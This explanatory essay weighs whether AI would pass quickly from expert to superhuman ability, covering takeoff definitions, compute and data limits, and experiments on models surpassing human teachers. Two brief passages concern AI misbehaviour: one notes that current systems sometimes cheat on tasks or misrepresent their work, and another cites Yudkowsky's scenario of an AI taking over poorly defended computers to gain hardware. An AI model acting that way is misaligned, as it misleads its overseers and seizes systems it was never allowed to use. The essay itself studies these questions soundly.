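# Whether AI would pass quickly from near-human to superhuman ability: human training data, compute limits and plateaus

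## What a fast takeoff is and what it would require

A *takeoff* is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as able as human experts to AI clearly better than them at most intellectual work. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or longer. The length matters because laws, safety research and defences against misuse take time to prepare. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a very fast takeoff would leave little time for this. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models.

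People who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect AI to do the research that improves AI. This feedback loop could end in a sharp acceleration called an *intelligence explosion*. People who expect a slow takeoff point to constraints that clever research may not ease quickly. Models learned from human text, large training runs need expensive chips that take years to add, and each round of improvement may bring less than the last.

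### Ways to measure the speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. Most of the present dispute is about moderate takeoffs, a category that includes both a takeoff of three months and one of five years.

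In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by world output instead. Takeoff is slow, by his definition, if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An economy that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period at most four times as long. Kokotajlo found only two cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, so it is safer to conclude that growth has never jumped in this way in better-documented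 times.

Output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed because it depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how good AI is. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but stays a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative, so that output leaps even though the technology developed slowly. Output can also grow slowly while AI improves quickly, if businesses are slow to adopt it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that forecasters disagree partly because some predict what AI will be able to do, while others predict when people will put it to use or when it will transform society.

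Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured a different period, from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose it because he thought the bigger disagreement was there, and he treated the later step to superintelligence only briefly, with a best guess of less than a year. He admits that it is hard to say what share of tasks AI can do, and that the list of tasks changes as the economy does.

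Definitions used in 2026 compare the speed of AI progress with its earlier pace. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a part of *Situational Awareness*, had already described automated researchers making a decade of human progress in algorithms in a much shorter time. Takeoff in this sense is a rate of progress, with no fixed start or finish. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, whether or not AI had passed human experts by then.

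Suppose AI matches human experts in January and is clearly better than them at most intellectual work by October, while world output grows 4 percent. Bostrom would classify this as a moderate takeoff. It would be too early to classify it by Christiano's test. Chan and colleagues would need to know how long the same advance would have taken at the old pace. From here on, "fast" means taking months rather than years, so this takeoff counts as fast.

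### How a developer makes and runs a model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. In *pretraining*, the developer starts with random numbers and feeds the model a huge collection of mostly human-written text. After each batch, software adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation a little more probable. The model is trained only to predict text, but it has to learn a good deal of mathematics to predict the next line of a proof well.

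*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training software adjusts the model's numbers to favour the attempts that scored well. For a *verifiable task*, such as a program with tests or a formal proof, scoring is automatic and cheap, and the model needs no human solution to copy. Chan and colleagues describe this as how recent progress in mathematics and coding has got around the limits of internet text and expert demonstrations. They leave open how far the method extends to fields such as biology, where real-world feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive.

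*Inference* means running the finished model. Its parameters usually stay fixed, and extra chips make it possible to run more copies at once or to let the model reason longer about each problem.

All of this takes *compute*, meaning computing work or capacity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates three uses of it. Training compute goes into teaching a new model, experiment compute into finding out which designs and training methods work, and inference compute into running finished models for users. More inference compute produces more output but doesn't improve the model, and compute used for experiments is unavailable for training or for serving users. Finished models can, however, work on the experiments themselves.

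Training, experiments and inference all require compute, and these uses are easy to confuse. Tadepalli's economic model, for example, covers only inference, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments would hold back progress.

### Where human level lies

A takeoff has no single start date, because AI does not reach expert level at everything at once. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Yet GPT-6, a 2026 OpenAI model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. Current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Abilities like these tend to come together in people, so "as good as an expert" describes a person much more precisely than it describes a model.

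This makes the starting point partly a matter of choice. If we measure a takeoff from when AI first overtakes experts in one field to when it has overtaken them in most, almost any takeoff is slow. If we start measuring when AI loses its last serious weakness, the takeoff may be over at once, because AI is by then far ahead nearly everywhere else. The reasonable starting point is somewhere between, and two people who agree on every measurement could still place it years apart.

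The speed of a takeoff depends more on AI's ability at AI research than on its ability in any other field. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that know their own workflows well. AI could then speed up its own development while it was still poor at many other things.

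### Three routes past human level

**Larger training runs.** The most direct route is to train a bigger model with more chips and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, suggested in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, perhaps by taking over poorly defended computers. A good reply, from a comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, is that if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already have used it on the way to human level.

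Chan and colleagues write that AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Anyone who wants a much larger run therefore has to wait for new chips, and building a chip factory takes years, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The run itself can take three months or more. Human text is also limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI could help design chips and eventually build the factories, but Forethought expects those feedback loops to start later and run more slowly than the one in software.

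**Better training methods get more from the same hardware.** If new methods let each calculation do the work of ten old ones, the developer gains as much as it would from having ten times as many chips. Researchers define *effective compute* as physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. AI has contributed to such gains for some years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training, and a 2022 project that used it to find a faster way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a model's computing time.

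This route requires no new factories, and a developer can put an improved model to work on further research almost immediately. The case for a fast takeoff therefore relies heavily on it, and on the possibility of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms, data and code keep progress accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed.

The main obstacle is that good ideas get used up. Tadepalli gives two examples of improvements that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. New ideas also need testing, which takes experiment compute, and an improvement to pretraining has its full effect only after another long run. Changes to the later stages of training reach a finished model sooner.

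**Many fast copies working together.** Once a developer has trained one expert-level model, it can run as many copies as its inference compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate this number for OpenAI, which has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per day of work is wrong by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate depends on the assumption that expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models, and it uses the amount of text produced as a rough measure of research.

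It also leaves open how much many copies of an AI could do. Tadepalli observes that, in the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hardly anyone would believe that of the students, and it is no safer to assume it of AI copies. Yudkowsky, who argues firmly for a fast takeoff, made much the same point in *Hard Takeoff* when he wrote that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Copies may duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish, and some tasks may still require people. In Tadepalli's model, a lasting acceleration on fixed hardware requires AI both to do more work per chip and to master a growing share of research tasks, and the slower of these two improvements sets the pace.

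The usual picture of a fast takeoff combines the routes. Copies of the AI do research that improves training methods, and better methods produce more capable models and allow each chip to run more copies. Larger training runs add to this, but only as fast as construction allows.

### Where the dispute came from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would design still better machines. He concluded, in a passage that Forethought reprints, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make." The passage contains no timetable. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the timetable online in late 2008, and MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky held that an AI improving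 its own methods would either stall or "go FOOM", because gentle growth in between would require a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. Hanson doubted that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could out-innovate everybody else. One reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* raised an objection that still seems right: improvement can compound at any rate, so the argument cannot distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one without a measured rate.

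Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) argued for a gradual takeoff on other grounds. A somewhat worse version of very capable AI would be easier to build and have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest arrive. Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was how quickly evolution produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI useful. Even so, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

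Neither side had much to measure in 2008. Much of the disagreement now turns on questions that evidence can at least narrow:

- Does a model that learned from human text slow down near the level of the people who wrote it? If so, can reinforcement learning carry it further, including in fields where nobody can check the answers cheaply?
- How much ability does a larger training run still buy, and how soon can companies pay for the chips, power and data?
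- With the stock of chips fixed, would automated researchers find improvements faster than improvements become harder to find? Or would they run short of compute for experiments first?
- Has measured progress sped up, held steady or begun to flatten?
- How much faster does AI research already go because of AI, and does that gain grow with each generation of models?

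## The argument that learning from human text slows near human level

In *On the future of language models* (2023), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the usual case for expecting AI to pass human experts quickly may fail for language models, because their ability comes from learning from human text. The usual case treats human ability as an arbitrary mark. Evolution and schooling happen to have made physicists as good as they are, and a machine has no particular reason to stop there. So if AI is improving fast as it nears expert level in some field, it will probably still be improving fast as it passes that level.

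A pretrained model answers a legal question well because people who know the law wrote much of the text it learned to predict. Models improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4 largely by getting closer to what knowledgeable people would write. Once a model's answers are about as good as the best people's, imitating people more closely adds little. Progress should therefore slow around the best human performance, and Cotton-Barratt calls it a mistake in principle to extrapolate the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 far into superhuman territory. This makes a relatively slow takeoff more likely, with several years of transformative growth, rather than weeks or months, before anything much stranger happens.

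The argument predicts a *break in the trend* near human level, where learning from human text gives out as a source of improvement and further progress depends on other sources and goes at their pace. It does not predict a *ceiling*, which language models could not exceed whatever anyone did. Suppose each generation of models halves its distance from the best possible imitation of expert writing, which scores 100. The first four models score 50, 75, 88 and 94, while a straight line through the first two scores would predict 125 for the fourth. A new training method might still take the fifth to 150, but how soon that would happen could not be predicted from the earlier scores.

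One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay objected that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence. Replying in the comments, Cotton-Barratt did not deny that scaled-up models would do superhuman things, but said the essay's claim was that they "break the trend line in the vicinity of human level", because the mechanism behind their improvement stops working, and that the other mechanisms "probably move a bit slower". The inference to a slow takeoff depends entirely on this second claim, which has the least argument behind it.

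### What a language model approximates

Cotton-Barratt describes three levels. The top level is the true distribution of human writing, meaning roughly how probable every possible text is, including texts people might have written in worlds slightly different from ours or slightly ahead of it. The middle level is the best model that could be trained on existing text with a network of less than astronomical size and a finite amount of compute, such as all the world's chips for a year. The bottom level is actual models, which learn from only part of the existing text and predict even that part less well than they could. Each generation of actual models gets a little closer to the middle level, which the essay compares to a drunk person sobering up.

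A system at the top level, which predicted human writing perfectly, would be enormously valuable. It would need a rich understanding of every kind of writer, and it could probably tell which new scientific theories were plausible continuations of current work. It would be a poor guide to radically different technology, because text describing such technology is more likely to be fiction. The best trainable model would have weaker versions of the same abilities. It would learn about the world only through text, so it might be unable to learn subjects that few people have written about or that everyone has described badly.

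So the argument depends on how people use a model, and it does not require human writing to contain only what humans know. People usually have the model continue a text as a capable person would, so the result is about as good as a capable person's work. For example, a model that perfectly predicted what a mediocre doctor would write would give mediocre medical advice. Roger Dearnaley makes this point in a parallel argument from 2023, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. A very large model might portray an average person better than any novelist could, but that person would still be average.

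### Whether predicting people takes more than human ability

Some months before Cotton-Barratt's essay, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human text does not limit a model to human intelligence. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a reader would have to factor it, which nobody can do if the numbers are large enough. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting what the researchers could find out only by running the experiment. Even a slip of the tongue is harder to predict than to make. A model as clever as the cleverest person who ever wrote online would therefore still make many prediction errors for training to correct.

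This rules out a ceiling set by the training task. It is a much weaker objection to the claim of a break, which is about what actual models learn before they approach the limit. Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a human in the limit, then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by predicting them. One could ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it write the step-by-step reasoning of a person trying to work that out. To the extent that the written reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from imitating human habits of thought. Christiano thought that each approach was better in some ways, that copying human steps was the most useful one for most economically relevant work, and that AI would transform the world well before it approached the limit.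 If he is right, the mechanism that Cotton-Barratt describes is the one that matters when a takeoff would begin.

Christiano also doubted that we can learn much from the difficulty of the full task. Suppose a game of rock paper scissors shows you your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit also replied that systems with limited resources have to choose which errors to reduce. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, but we can infer very little from that about what they can do.

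Cotton-Barratt gives a reason why some of these errors will remain. A model produces each token with one pass through its network, which allows only a limited amount of calculation. In one pass, a model can look up a great deal of stored knowledge and apply some rules of thumb, but it cannot do enough calculation to divide a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one and give the remainder. Even the best model trainable on existing text would almost always get this wrong unless it could write out its working, however strongly training pushed it towards the right answer.

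In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in random passages of web text. The participants made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29 percent of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. A model with about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 beat every participant. Practice helped little. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. Some of the gap between people and models may come from the odd way that models split text into tokens, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a separate experiment, they estimated the probabilities that people assign to possible next tokens, and small models again did better than people.

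Models were therefore far ahead of people at their training task while researchers still considered them worse than people at answering questions and writing code. Yudkowsky was right that prediction does not level off at human skill, but the models' lead had not turned into superhuman ability at useful work. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that this was because training counts every token equally. A model gets as much credit for guessing that "capital" follows "the" as for knowing which country Nairobi is the capital of, but people care almost entirely about the second kind of guess. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' lead may partly reflect how many facts they store, and that a system can predict text better than people and still plan badly.

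It would be rash to conclude that a language model can only imitate because it learned from human text, or that it must be gaining superhuman abilities because its training task has no upper limit. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, compares language models with human brains, which learn by predicting what their senses will register next. People plainly use what they learn that way to do more than predict.

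### Text that contains more than its authors knew

Some text on the internet records things that no person worked out. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. A model has to play about as well as Stockfish to predict the moves, even though a person may have typed them. Readers of the post added share prices and the results of experiments. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay mentioned weather readings, server logs and gene sequences, where a model's accuracy isn't particularly related to how well people would do.

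This objection is correct, and it limits the argument to abilities that a model learns from human work. How much the objection matters depends on the field. Game records could teach a model superhuman chess, if its network can support that. It is harder to think of a comparable record for legal advice or managing a company, where nearly all the text expresses what someone thought.

Human text also has many authors. One reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* observed that a system matching the best specialist in every field would be far more capable than any one person, even if it never combined the fields. Such a system might also avoid errors made by the people who wrote the text. If different people make different errors, the most likely continuation can be better than what any one of them consistently writes. The next section describes experiments that tested this. These points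 are compatible with the argument of Cotton-Barratt, whose essay describes language models as emulating humanity's collective intelligence rather than any individual's. But they imply that the slowdown should come at a higher level, closer to that of a well-organised panel of experts than that of a single expert. If takeoff is defined by comparing AI with individual experts, a model could then complete much of it before the slowdown.

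A model might also extrapolate. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person had ever lived. The model would have learned from ordinary people how thoughts and characteristics lead to behaviour, and could use that to work out how such a person would act. He thought this would work to a pretty decent degree, though not indefinitely.

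In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley suggests that a model trained on the writing of people with IQs up to about 160 might convincingly simulate someone with an IQ of 180 or 200, or on a generous view 240. Faster and more accurate versions of familiar thinking are easy to extrapolate. It is much harder to extrapolate to abilities that nobody in the data has, or to what a whole society of such minds would discover by building on each other's work. Film writers have the same trouble writing characters who are geniuses. The reasoning is plausible, but the numbers are guesses, and it is not clear what an IQ of 240 would mean, because IQ is a ranking within a population.

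### Two ways past the break

Cotton-Barratt expected that training a model to do a task well, rather than to imitate human writing about it, could produce superhuman performance wherever success is well defined and data is plentiful. Examples include choosing winning chess moves and writing persuasively for an audience whose reactions the developer can record. The approach is poorly suited to building a profitable company, because each attempt takes years and yields very little data. Cotton-Barratt calls this approach *finetuning*, meaning any further training of a pretrained model, including reinforcement learning.

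*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ends with a similar exception for mathematics, and perhaps coding, where automatic checking could let developers generate good training data quickly and raise performance far above human level. Dearnaley doubted that this would extend to enough other fields for a fast takeoff, and thought vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before equally able AI scientists.

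By 2025 some leading researchers wanted AI agents to rely much more on learning from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed this because they thought the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science was "rapidly approaching a limit".

People often give better answers when they have time to think, and it is easy to give a model more time. If a model's quick answers are about as good as a person's quick answers, its considered answers could be better than most of what people produce. Cotton-Barratt notes that extra thinking time alone might take a model only as far as a group of people working slowly and carefully.

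To go further, the model has to learn from its own reflection. Developers could collect the answers it reaches after reflection and train the next model to give answers of that quality immediately. That model's reflection would start from a higher level and produce better text for its successor. For this cycle to continue, performance must keep rising with more thinking, more or less without limit. Cotton-Barratt thought that the models of 2023 probably did not meet this condition but that humanity as a whole probably did, because people today are in many ways meaningfully smarter than people in the eleventh century.

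### The price of a better training text

Cotton-Barratt gives a first estimate, which the essay calls hacky, of what one such round would cost. Cotton-Barratt assumes that GPT-4 learned from about a petabyte of text, or a million gigabytes. In mid-2023 GPT-4 cost around $0.10 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words, or 4,500 bytes). A petabyte is about 220 billion times that length, so having GPT-4 write that much would cost about $22 billion, the same order of magnitude as the essay's round figure of $10 billion. The essay then adjusts its figure for four considerations.

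| Consideration | Effect on the price | Size of the effect, as guessed in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can probably upgrade much less than the whole text | Lowers it | Perhaps several powers of ten |
| Running a model may cost its owner much less than customers pay | Lowers it | Maybe a factor of ten |
| Greater demand for compute may make it more expensive | Raises it | Maybe a factor of ten |
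| Each sentence has to come out of long reflection, most of which never enters the text | Raises it | Perhaps a few powers of ten |

Cotton-Barratt estimates that each upgrade would cost $100 million to $100 billion, but the guesses behind that estimate allow a wider range. If "several" and "a few" both mean three, that range runs from $1 million to $100 trillion. The starting price is also out of date, and any fall in the cost of producing text of a given quality lowers the whole range in proportion.

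The benefit is even less certain. Cotton-Barratt guesses that one upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, and that once the process worked well, it could deliver centuries of that progress in a year. The essay nonetheless calls this "the slow, boring path to superintelligence".

If each upgrade is worth 20 years of progress, two centuries of progress in one year would require ten upgrades, at a total price between $1 billion and $1 trillion. If every upgrade needed a new three-month pretraining run, only four would fit in the year, and each would have to be worth 50 years. Finetuning on the new text may be quicker, and Cotton-Barratt expects the real process to be more continuous than a series of separate upgrades. The estimate covers only producing the text, not the cost and time of training on it.

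*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* gives a less favourable calculation, in which every round takes more computation than the last. Suppose an AI that is *k* times as smart needs a model *k* times as large, and that a model *k* times as large needs *k* times as much text. Each word of that text takes *k* times as much computation to produce, because a larger model has to write it. The whole text therefore takes *k*² times as much computation as the previous one. If the available computing power has grown only *k*-fold, the round takes *k* times as long. With *k* equal to 2, a first round of three months would lead to rounds of six months, a year and two years. Some of the new text would also have to report real experiments, which themselves take time.

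Dearnaley admits choosing that rate of growth in computing power because it gives an interesting result. Dearnaley expects computing power to grow much faster in the early rounds, in which case progress would still accelerate. The calculation is therefore a reason to expect a slowdown eventually, as hardware nears its physical limits, but a much weaker reason to expect one just above human level.

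### Which abilities the argument covers

The emulation argument applies to what a model has learned from people's work, such as knowledge of the law or skill at strategic advice. Cotton-Barratt excludes abilities that belong to the training process, such as how well it learns a language or, probably, how well it generalises from patterns. The old premise still holds for these abilities, and AI could pass human level in them without slowing down. This exception matters for takeoff because a better learner would learn more from each experiment or attempt at a task, and so make faster progress after the break. It would also reach the limit of the existing text sooner, but that would only make the break come earlier.

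The argument also doesn't cover how fast a model runs or how many copies of it there are. Cotton-Barratt thinks that many fast copies of a model no better than a human expert could be enough to transform the world.

If the argument is right, each generation of models will gain less as its answers approach the best people's. Gains that continued at the old pace well beyond that level would show that it is wrong. This evidence would have to come from a model that had only been pretrained, on tasks where the text records little besides human work. Released models cannot easily provide it, because their developers combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and a defender of the argument can attribute any superhuman result to those methods. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the question of what a model could do by learning only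 from human text had already become academic.

Developers can train models directly on success in mathematics, so superhuman results there are not evidence against a break near human level. But those results came within three years of Cotton-Barratt's essay, which casts some doubt on the claim that other mechanisms move more slowly than imitation. If progress in mathematics did slow when imitation was no longer enough, the slowdown was short. Progress could still slow near human level in fields where answers are hard to check, and this could make a takeoff slow.

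## Experiments on models surpassing the people they learned from

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A model trained only to imitate a group of people can outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three small language models to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, using games from a database of about a billion played between people on the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and the third from those up to 1500. The models were not given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

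The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement came from how the researchers turned predictions into moves. A model gives every possible move a probability. If the program plays each move as often as the model predicts, it reproduces the whole mixture of players, mistakes included. Zhang and colleagues prove that the program then cannot outperform the best player, assuming that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example. Lowering a setting called *temperature* makes the program favour more likely moves instead, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely one.

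Suppose players in a certain position find the best move 40 percent of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10 percent of the time. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises that figure to 73 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100 percent. The effect is like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because no single mistake is as common.

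Voting removes errors only when people make different ones. Now suppose that 50 percent of players make the same mistake in a position, 40 percent find the best move and 10 percent do something else. The mistake gets the most votes, so the low-temperature program makes it every time and plays this position worse than the people it learned from.

That probably explains why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choices varied in common positions, and found the least variety in the games of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that more than mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. So voting raised the two weaker models to about the same level but did not improve the third. The researchers also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise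 solutions a human expert could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with facts. They invented a world of people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20 percent of the facts about it and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly. Real misconceptions tend to be shared, so the researchers also tested experts who write mostly about what they know. A model could then be highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts.

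A model might also combine facts that no single expert knows together, such as who founded a company and where that founder was born. This could in principle take a model further than voting, because many discoveries combine things that were already known separately. But a two-step lookup in an invented world is weak evidence that it would. The better-supported effects are consistent with imitation levelling off near the ability of a well-organised panel of experts, and are no reason to expect improvement to continue past that point.

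### Go with and without human games

An older experiment measured how much further a system can get by learning from results. AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) started with random moves in the board game Go and learned entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches many possible continuations and usually finds a better move than its network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game, and the improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. Cotton-Barratt later described a similar cycle for language models, with reflection in place of search.

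*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, tested the value of human games by comparing AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, with a copy of its network trained to predict human experts' moves. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network still predicted human moves better, so at this level better prediction of human moves did not mean stronger play. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

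DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared several programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75 percent of games.

| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Learned from them first, then from self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Similar approach to AlphaGo Fan | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Used human data, with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm | 4,858 |
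| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel to a language model than AlphaGo Zero, which people usually cite as proof that human data holds a system back. Master used human data and still beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. Zero beat Master 89–11, so human data may have weakened Master somewhat, but it clearly didn't keep Master near human level. The improved algorithm mattered more, since Master was rated over 1,100 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee and only 327 below Zero.

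Go is unusually well suited to this method because its rules define a perfect simulator, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games in days. The experiment shows that learning from results can go far beyond learning from people under these conditions, but it provides very little evidence about law or management.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied a similar idea to a language model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and e-books. The model made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. It earned a reward for a correct answer in the requested format, and DeepSeek gave it no examples of human reasoning to copy. During training, its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Voting, by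 taking the most common of several answers, raised the score to 86.7 percent. The model learned to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches.

Both scores were well above the average human contestant's, though that is a much lower standard than an expert's. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, the model had already been pretrained on text. DeepSeek notes that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for the training to select from.

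Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning does more than select from what a model can already do. They used a test called *pass-at-k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's *k* attempts is right. If a model before reinforcement learning (the *base model*) solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, it scores 5 percent at one attempt and about 99.9 percent at 128. If training then makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, it scores 50 percent at either number. Its score at one attempt is ten times higher than before, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

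Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the solutions to 25 hard problems that the base model had rarely solved, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

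Yue and colleagues limit this conclusion to the methods of the time and leave open whether much more training would change it. If it held in general, reinforcement learning would only bring out what a model had learned from people, further progress would have to wait for better pretraining, and Cotton-Barratt's break in the trend would be hard to avoid. The researchers also found that fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems the small model can solve. A developer can therefore pass on what one model discovers to the next, so the first round of pretraining need not set a permanent limit.

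### Whether the training adds new abilities

A model gets no reward for a problem it never solves, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that would need a new method, and that training on them needs some outside structure to get started.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) supplied that structure in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language, based on an old computer game, and wrote puzzles in it so that the pretraining text could not have contained any solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions.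 For about another 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to almost 100 percent.

This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model could do in a realistic number of attempts. But it doesn't show that such gains are routine, because the same recipe failed completely on a harder family of puzzles. Training on easier puzzles beforehand could replace partial credit only when the easier puzzles resembled the target, and people had to choose those puzzles.

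Sun and colleagues also tested how far the new skills extend by training the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It then solved 50 to 75 percent of somewhat harder versions, but under 10 percent of the hardest. Its score rose from near zero to 60 or 70 percent on several combinations of features that had appeared only separately in training, such as a moving box with gravity. The score stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a less favourable result in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both.

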